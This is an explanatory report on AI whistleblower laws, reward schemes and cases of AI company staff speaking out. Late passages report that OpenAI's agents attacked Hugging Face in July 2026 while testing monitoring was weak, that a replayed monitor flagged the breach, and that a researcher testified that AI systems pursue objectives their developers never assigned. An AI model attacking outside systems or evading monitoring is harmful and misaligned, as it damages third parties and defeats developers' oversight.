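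Since 1999, British law has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosing this is in the public interest. This applies whether or not anyone has broken the law, so Britain avoids California's original gap. Workers can report most easily to their employer or to an official body on a government list, and face stricter conditions for going to the press. This is a weakness for AI because Britain has no general AI regulator that could serve as the obvious recipient. Bills in the House of Lords have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but earlier versions failed to become law.

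### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and House members introduced a matching bill, H.R. 3460.

The bill would cover employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would protect reports of violations of federal law involving AI, and of failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would separately protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. People could report internally or to regulators, the Department of Justice or Congress.

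Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the person could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

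In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most of the standards for a strong law. They propose changes to what people can report, who has protection, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. They identify gaps in protection for evaluators hired to test frontier models and for employees who report violations of state AI laws. Unless the bill covers such violations, an employee who reported only that her company had violated its framework under SB 53 might not have federal protection.

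The bill has made little progress. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still there. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A broader proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), could overtake it. This discussion draft from June has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, followed by a part on "federalization". California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a federal law replaced California's rules on frameworks but protected only reports of federal violations, staff could lose some of their current protection.

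| Law or bill | Protects reports of legal but dangerous conduct? | Covers contractors? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes |
| EU directive | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Many of them |
| Federal bill | Yes | Yes |

### Do these laws encourage people to report?

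No study has yet measured the effect of SB 53, but research on other industries suggests that people report more when retaliation would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when US states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, employees filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace regulator.

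This is better evidence than a survey, because it concerns real complaints and the states did not raise benefits to encourage them. But it shows the effect of money that arrives soon after a dismissal, whereas employees who rely on a legal right are paid only if they win or settle. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to frontier developers, because California's unemployment benefit is a few hundred dollars a week and an AI engineer may lose shares worth millions.

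Employees rarely won whistleblower cases in the first three years of an earlier US law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from that period and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Some of the other complaints may have been weak, and some employees who did not win received a settlement.

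As under SB 53, once those employees showed that their report had contributed to their treatment, the employer had to meet the higher standard of proof. Many lost before reaching that stage because officials decided that the law did not cover them or the kind of misconduct they had reported. SB 53 combines this burden of proof, which favours employees, with narrow definitions, so its first cases may also depend on who is a covered employee and what counts as a catastrophic risk.

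The example from the first section shows how little a small chance of winning would help. The engineer's reasons for reporting came to 15 and her expected loss from retaliation, *qL*, came to 24. Suppose she would sue if the company punished her, and would win full compensation with probability *w*. Her expected loss becomes

*qL*(1 − *w*)

If *w* is 6.5%, the loss falls only to 22.4 and she stays silent. She would report only if *w* were above 37.5%. But if the law deterred her employer enough to cut the chance of retaliation from 40% to below 25%, she would report even if she expected no help from a court. A protection law therefore has to change how employers behave, and a $10,000 fine seems unlikely to do that.

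Even employees who clearly have legal protection find it difficult to prove why they were dismissed. The employer can usually point to a reorganisation, a poor performance review or a breach of confidentiality, and it holds most of the documents. The task is easier when employees have to show only that their whistleblowing was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trevor Murray, an analyst whom the bank UBS had dismissed in 2012, did not have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. But the next year an appeals court ordered a new trial because of the judge's instructions to the jury.

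The employee also has to show that the people who punished her knew about the report. WhatsApp's former head of security has filed four versions of a retaliation complaint against Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta argues that he still has not shown that the managers responsible knew of his reports (Law360, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

Reporting through an anonymous channel makes retaliation less likely, but this requirement makes it harder to prove, because a manager who guesses that an employee made the report and punishes her for it can deny having known. She can reduce this risk by keeping the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, which prove that she made a report but don't prove that her manager found out.

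### An engineer reports weak protection of model weights

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a company that meets both of SB 53's tests for a large frontier developer. She discovers that 300 employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model to outside storage, and that nobody records who does. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then writes to the Attorney General. Six weeks later the company dismisses her, citing a reorganisation.

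A court would first ask whether she is a covered employee. For this purpose, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to weights that results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. If her job is to secure the weights, she has a good argument that she manages the risk of such an incident. The company might reply that it loses no property when a thief copies the weights, because it still has the originals, and that a fall in its share price does not count under SB 53. But someone could also use a stolen model to damage other people's property, for example in a cyberattack. If she trains models and came across the problem by chance, her argument is much weaker.

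She then needs reasonable cause to believe that her report reveals a violation or a catastrophic danger. SB 53 requires the company to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and to do what it describes, but the law sets no minimum standard of security. If the company promises in its framework that only staff who need the weights can copy them and that it logs every transfer, she can compare the promise with what she saw. If it promises only "industry-standard safeguards", she would need evidence of what the industry does.

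Without a clear violation, she would have to rely on the danger, perhaps by arguing that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it to make a biological weapon. That argument would be strong if the company's own tests had found that the model gives expert-level help with such weapons, but weak if she knew only that the model was valuable. A fear that criminals would direct the model to hack banks would not qualify, because humans would be supervising the model.

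SB 53 recognises both her manager and the Attorney General as recipients of a report. Telling her manager in person also helps her case, because he cannot claim that he didn't know. If he helped choose who lost their jobs, the six-week gap would be evidence that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, perhaps with a list of redundancies drawn up before she spoke. Meanwhile, she could ask the court for a temporary order reinstating her.

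Small changes to the facts could change the outcome:

| Her role | What the framework promises | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Specific controls that the company does not have | Protected by SB 53 |
| Researcher outside safety and security | Specific controls that the company does not have | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Security engineer | Vague safeguards | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger |
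| Researcher outside safety and security | Vague safeguards | Probably unprotected |
| Contractor | Either | Probably unprotected |

SB 53 would not protect a whistleblower for any disclosure she made to a journalist instead of one of the recipients the law lists.

The federal bill would fit her case better because it specifically covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. She would not need to predict 50 deaths, and a contractor could make the same report. If she worked in the company's Paris office, the wording of the framework would matter less, because the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the developer has promised.

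## Whistleblower offices and payments for information

A law against retaliation can at best return what whistleblowers lost by reporting. Some US laws also provide payments for useful information. The most closely studied schemes deal with fraud, so the evidence comes mainly from accounting and government contracts.

### How the SEC handles a tip

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, pays for information about violations of securities law, such as a company recording sales that never took place, under a programme that Congress created in 2010. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describe the process. Whistleblowers report the violation on a form, online or on paper, and sign it under penalty of perjury. They can stay anonymous, but to remain eligible for an award they need a lawyer to submit the information for them. The SEC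 will not release their names in response to freedom of information requests, though it may have to hand over documents that identify them if the case goes to court.

Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence read a whistleblower's tip and decide whether it merits further review. They are more likely to decide that it does if she names the people involved, describes particular transactions and points to internal documents. They then pass the tip to a regional office or a specialist unit. The SEC investigates in confidence and generally won't tell her whether it has opened a case.

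If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. Staff recommend a decision, which she can contest before the commissioners decide. She can appeal a refusal to a court, but she can't appeal the amount of an award if the commissioners followed their own rules.

An award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If 30% comes to $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% unless something counts against the whistleblower, such as taking part in the fraud or waiting too long to report it. A whistleblower whose employer paid $4 million would therefore expect $1.2 million, and one whose employer paid nothing would get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators significant time and won an award, but received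 no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

A whistleblower does not have to tell her employer before going to the SEC. If she does, and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. This removes one reason to skip the internal channel, the fear that somebody else will reach the SEC first. She also gets credit for anything the company's investigation uncovers and the company passes on to the SEC.

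### The SEC's latest figures

The SEC granted 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The total varies sharply from year to year. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) gives about $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. A few large cases can account for most of the difference. One award of more than $50 million, which Bloomberg Law reported in April in *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026), makes up about a third of the 2026 total.

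Future awards depend on the sanctions the SEC imposes now. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the same year, but a court treated $235 million of that as already paid in another case. If whistleblowers had prompted all these cases and earned 30% of the remaining $860 million, they would share $258 million, less than half of what the SEC awarded in 2023.

Few tips lead to a payment. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, about 12,000 of them from two people. That year it gave awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% of those who got a final decision on a claim received an award. Most people who send a tip never file a claim.

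### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act goes further than the SEC programme by letting a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. Congress passed it in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. The court keeps the lawsuit secret at first so the Department of Justice can investigate without the company knowing. The department then decides whether to join the case, and if it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

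Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, report that whistleblowers filed 12,643 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1987 and 2018 and received more than $7 billion. Healthcare companies, which bill the government for treating patients, account for nearly half of the money recovered under the Act.

The Act can also cover false promises about security. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The former chief information officer of one of its laboratories had brought the suit and received $250,000. An AI developer that sold models to the government and misrepresented how it protected them could face a similar suit.

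### Whether payment exposes more fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the study of 216 corporate frauds that Butler and colleagues cited, also tested whether money affects whistleblowing. It covered alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first exposed it, and checked each other's judgements. Excluding frauds that companies disclosed themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

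Employees in healthcare, unlike those in most other industries, could often sue under the False Claims Act. They exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% exposed by employees elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues considered whether people in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or whether healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, letting more staff see what executives were doing, but neither explanation removed the gap. However, employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, so the healthcare figure is based on a handful of cases, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways nobody measured.

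The same data offer little support for relying on protection alone. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley protections in 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors became much more active in the same period, which would have reduced everyone else's share even if employees had reported as often as before.

Dey and colleagues had a better way to isolate the effect of money. Each federal appeals court covers a group of states, and three appeals court decisions, made at different times, made False Claims Act suits more rewarding only in the states they covered, for instance by increasing the damages that a whistleblower could share. The researchers used more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare the change in courts bound by each decision with the change in other courts over the same period. This comes close to an experiment because neither the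 whistleblowers nor the companies they accused chose where the rules would change.

Courts where the rewards rose received 6.9% more suits. The increase is modest, but the decisions only made an existing reward somewhat larger. The study therefore can't show how many people would come forward if a government introduced payment where none existed, as it would have to for AI.

### Whether payment prevents fraud

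Rewards can also work without anyone claiming them, if managers behave better because they expect staff to report them. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in a 2022 study of the SEC programme. They compared companies newly exposed to the threat of paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced it under state versions of the False Claims Act because state pension funds owned their shares. After the programme began, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* concludes from Lee's research that these incentives can help deter fraud.

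Researchers can count only the frauds that somebody discovers. If paid whistleblowers expose more frauds, the count should rise, masking any deterrence. The fall in the count is therefore stronger evidence of deterrence than it would be if the programme had no effect on detection. However, companies may have learned to hide fraud better.

Jaron Wilde's 2017 study found that after employees filed retaliation complaints with the US government, the companies they accused became less likely to have accounting irregularities and less aggressive in avoiding tax. The change lasted at least two years, though a company in trouble might have replaced its managers or tightened its accounts anyway. Wilde did not test the effect of paying whistleblowers, but his result is evidence that a report can change a company's conduct, which reward schemes depend on.

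### Weak claims and bypassed channels

Critics have long argued that rewards encourage people to file baseless claims in the hope of a payout. Dyck and colleagues found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries, but they counted shareholder lawsuits, so their figure doesn't include worthless tips that employees send to regulators.

Dey and colleagues test more directly whether larger rewards mainly attract weak claims. With larger rewards, the share of suits that the Department of Justice joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. The share it joined should have fallen if the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims. The department also investigated for 36.5% longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the information was more valuable. Longer investigations could also mean that officials had more suits to get through,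 so the joining and settlement rates are the stronger evidence.

The SEC's experience is less reassuring, since two people can send it 12,000 tips in a year. Sending a tip takes little effort, whereas a False Claims Act suit requires a lawyer and years of work, which discourages people with poor evidence. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. That rule addresses unearned award claims, but staff still have to read the tips.

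Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. If regulators regularly punished innocent companies, obeying the law would protect companies less, so they would have less reason to obey it. This argument is fair as long as the office can sort tips well. The paper also notes complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips.

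A second objection is that employees will go straight to the government instead of giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing. Most SEC award winners had also complained internally first, according to AIWI's figures. But both findings cover only people who eventually went outside the company, so they can't show whether the prospect of money makes employees less patient with a company that is slowly correcting its mistake.

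Payment might also weaken the moral motive for reporting, because people who would have acted out of conscience may not want to look as if they did it for money. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence on this effect but concluded that rewards make people more likely to report.

### What whistleblowing costs

Dyck and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 employee whistleblowers whose names became public (82%) alleged that they had been forced out or given significantly different duties. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again. The three whose False Claims Act suits had settled received an average of $46.7 million.

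Dey and colleagues followed a much larger group, up to 1,168 whistleblowers, and reached a milder conclusion. More than a third said in their lawsuits the company had dismissed them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people suing a company have a reason to describe it harshly.

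Most of the whistleblowers found work again. The researchers traced the careers of 89 of them through a professional networking site, and the average whistleblower had a new job within about a year. For 52%, the new job was at least as good as the old one, and another 21% became self-employed. About eight years after filing, 42% worked in a different industry. These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fare, because people whose careers went badly may be less likely to keep a public profile.

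The researchers compared whistleblowers' incomes with those of colleagues of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 lower, even ten years later. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years.

That comparison is rough because the researchers did not see anyone's pay and instead used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is also an average, and a whistleblower whose suit fails gets no reward. The evidence still suggests that a reward can roughly compensate an ordinary healthcare employee for the damage, but an AI researcher with shares in a fast-growing company has much more to lose.

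### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied people who had reported wrongdoing in other fields to learn what an office for AI whistleblowers would need. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one by Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the report.

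| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the higher figure counts every one as a yes.

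The typical whistleblower was a well-educated employee in their forties at a large organisation. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, which in most cases was still going on. In at least 40% of cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act, and in at least 47% they risked losing friends or standing. They feared retaliation in at least 43% of cases, and four people received death threats.

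The figure for money is weak evidence of what a reward scheme would do. It includes people who hoped to benefit inside their own organisation, such as an auditor who might expect credit for finding a fraud, and only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, an outsider who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud, was the only person Beri and Baker found who may have acted for money alone.

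A larger problem is that everyone on the lists became well known. People who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the true share of whistleblowers who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. The focus on famous cases may also explain why half reported externally first, since a complaint that a company quietly resolves doesn't make anyone famous. By contrast, most of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers Iwasaki described had first reported internally.

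The other problem is that the study includes only people who reported, and all 30 had some success. If nine in ten whistleblowers acted partly from conscience, but nine in ten of their silent colleagues were just as troubled, conscience would not explain who becomes a whistleblower. The study also probably understates how strongly fear of retaliation discourages reporting, because it leaves out people who kept quiet out of fear. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

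The judgements about motive are also less certain than the percentages make them look. Whistleblowers like to be seen as principled, and although Beri compared several accounts of each case, no second researcher independently scored the cases. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence agencies, where employees face criminal charges for disclosing secrets, so these cases are less relevant to an engineer at a company.

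Beri and Baker recommend that an AI office pay rewards, accept anonymous tips, protect people from retaliation and advise those who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, who might know about AI chips being smuggled past US export controls. Their data are consistent with these proposals but are not a strong test of them. The case for payment in particular rests mostly on the finance research, as they largely acknowledge.

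### Would a share of the fine be enough?

An award adds a term to the reporting decision described in the first section. A person now reports if

*pB* + *M* + *aR* > *qL*

Here *R* is the size of the award and *a* is the chance of receiving it. Both depend on the law. If the state pays a share *f* of a sanction *S*, then *R* = *fS*.

California's SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 10% to 30% of the fine would get at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo put equity worth nearly $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI.

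Suppose the engineer in the first section also stands to lose $2 million. Her loss was 60 on the invented scale, so one point is worth about $33,000. With a 40% chance of retaliation, her expected loss is $800,000. Her conscience and her hope of getting the problem fixed are worth 15 points, or $500,000. To change her decision, the expected award *aR* has to be more than the remaining $300,000. The sanction must therefore exceed $300,000 divided by *af*:

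| Her chance of being paid | Sanction needed if she gets 10% | Sanction needed if she gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $6 million | $2 million |
| 20% | $15 million | $5 million |
| 5% | $60 million | $20 million |

Even if she were certain to receive 30% of the largest fine for a single violation, she would only break even. If her chance of receiving it were a more realistic 20%, the company would have to pay the maximum fine for more than five violations for her to break even. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing for one violation, because awards require sanctions of more than $1 million.

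A more generous share would not solve this. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% unless the fines are very large, but note that the award must stay below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the award and split the profit. With a 20% chance of payment, even an award of the whole $1 million fine would be worth only $200,000 on average to the whistleblower.

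The size of the fine matters much more. Before its late amendments, SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million. Thirty per cent of that is $3 million, and she would report if she thought her chance of getting it was above 10%. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and a reward of a tenth of that would change almost anyone's calculation. But the EU's whistleblower directive does not require governments to pay rewards.

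These calculations ignore delay and risk aversion, so they probably overstate the value of the reward. Retaliation can come within weeks, while the three settled False Claims Act cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample took between five and ten years. A cautious person would also give more weight to a likely loss than to an unlikely gain. But many AI employees have less than $2 million at stake, and a contractor who tests models for an hourly wage might find $100,000 very persuasive.

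### What a reward scheme would need in AI

The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. A similar scheme for AI would pay nothing for reporting a danger that broke no law, even where SB 53 protects the person who reported it. For such a scheme to offer meaningful rewards, lawmakers would first have to set rules specific enough to break, such as a minimum testing period, with penalties in the tens of millions of dollars.

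They could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads a regulator to act, whether or not it fines anyone. The SEC's award fund, which is financed by sanctions collected from violators, held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. An AI fund would have to start with public money or a levy on developers. It would also need another way to judge whether information was useful, since it could not rely on a successful prosecution to show this. If an official only had to find a warning interesting, staff might be paid for ordinary disagreements about how much testing is enough.

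A fixed payment could be made sooner than a share of a fine, which matters because an award paid years after a model's release does nothing to stop the release. A share of the fine can even reward waiting, since a larger violation brings a larger fine. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025. An AI office would need a stricter rule, perhaps one that pays the most for warnings received before a launch.

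The office would also need staff who can tell a dangerous gap in testing from a reasonable shortcut, and the companies it watched would be competing to hire them. Without such staff, it could not tell which tips to act on. The SEC's system for letting people submit anonymous tips through a lawyer would be easier to copy.

For now, an AI employee who wants a reward has to fit her concern into laws written to combat fraud. If a developer falsely told investors that it had finished its safety tests, she could report that to the SEC, whose sanctions would not be capped at $1 million. She would have to show that the company misled investors about something that mattered to them, rather than that the model was dangerous.

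## What happened when AI company staff spoke out

The AI company staff who have spoken out so far had no prospect of a reward, and some risked losing large sums. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI. That may reflect how OpenAI treats its staff, but journalists have also watched it more closely than its rivals since it released ChatGPT in 2022.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models became more capable. OpenAI asked him and other departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his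 family's wealth.

The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. On 23 May OpenAI began telling former staff that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

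This is the clearest case of an AI company changing its conduct because someone spoke out. OpenAI reversed itself within a week of the first article, and nothing else that happened that week explains why it would drop the clause. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping it, because by Altman's account it had never used the power the clause gave it. Keeping the clause would have angered the staff it needed.

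Former staff who had signed the agreements could neither criticise OpenAI nor explain why they were silent, so their silence before 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them had criticisms.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. OpenAI's supplier code required suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and that same month Senator Schatz and four colleagues asked whether OpenAI did the same. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman, pointing to a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what the company did. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October.

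### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

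The signers, whose full text VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies for four promises. Two and a half years later, companies have met some of them in part:

| What the signers asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity for criticising | OpenAI released most former staff from such agreements, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not enforce its own against people raising safety concerns |
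| An anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body | Several companies have anonymous internal channels, but none is known to offer a single route to all three |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Disputed, especially at OpenAI |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No frontier developer is known to have promised this |

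The companies have done the most about the requests that were easiest for them to grant. With an anonymous hotline, a company still controls what happens to a report. The fourth promise would let an employee decide that the company had failed and then publish its secrets, and even a well-meaning company might fear that someone would do so too soon.

OpenAI made no new concessions in its first response, a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, both of which it had set up before the letter appeared.

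Platformer criticised the signers for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The criticism is fair, because readers could not judge the accusation with so few facts. But the signers' complaint was that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details.

Kokotajlo made one claim that others could check. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first disputed this, but after the article appeared it looked again and confirmed that it had run the test without the board's review.

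William Saunders, another signer, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months later, and Saunders's testimony may have helped its supporters.

### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

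The letter's signers went public, but most people who object do so inside the company, and outsiders rarely learn what they said. One internal warning became public after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an account that members of Congress took from *The New York Times*. In that account, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that they needed quick tests to keep to the release schedule.

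Usually nobody finds out whether an employee who loses an argument about safety was right, but in this case there is some evidence. On 29 October OpenAI said it had tested its new monitoring systems on a replay of the attack, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If the company had installed similar monitors when the two employees raised the problem, staff might have had more than a day to shut the agents down.

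The replay is not conclusive, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for. The case also came to light because the attack happened, and journalists do not look for warnings that no disaster followed. Executives at a large company hear many warnings, so a manager who dismissed this one may have heard ten others that turned out to be mistaken.

Still, the case shows that an internal report can fail even when it reaches people with the power to fix the problem. The two employees noticed the problem and judged it serious, but the executives they told chose to move quickly. Better legal protection or a new hotline would have added little, since the executives already had the information.

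### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, whose team wrote rules for using its products. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal in February, along with her opposition to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. She worried that it would harm some users and that OpenAI could not reliably keep it from teenagers.

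OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The evidence about the alleged discrimination is private, as it usually is in such cases, partly to protect the person who complained. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the dismissal was justified or a pretext. Managers may also have responded more harshly to a sincere complaint because the dismissed employee had been an obstacle. Even then, California's SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because the harms she feared fall well short of its definition of a catastrophic risk.

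OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026 but put it on hold in March. Her objections may have contributed, though she was reportedly not the only person who advised against it.

### Resigning in public

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also said the company should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety. OpenAI replied that it did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that delays would be acceptable (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

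Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months to August. Kokotajlo told the magazine of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He had already left the company, so he was probably relying on what colleagues told him.

These departures harmed safety as well as OpenAI, because when the most worried employees leave, fewer people remain who would notice the next problem or object to it. But Leike joined Anthropic, and a company that loses respected researchers to a rival has a reason to treat the next ones better.

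Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew more attention because they followed the Hugging Face attack. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a statement on X in early September. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never assigned, according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes".

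Neither an internal channel nor a fraud regulator would have helped him much, because he was concerned about what the whole industry is unable to do rather than a single broken rule. A city council also has little power over frontier developers, so the testimony probably mattered mainly as publicity.

On 12 September, soon after Coxon's statement, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to safety concerns and notes that Coxon's resignation caught lawmakers' attention. Nobody can tell how much the resignation contributed, because OpenAI was under other pressures too. More than a thousand staff at top AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and in late August the evaluator METR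 had published a detailed report on the attack.

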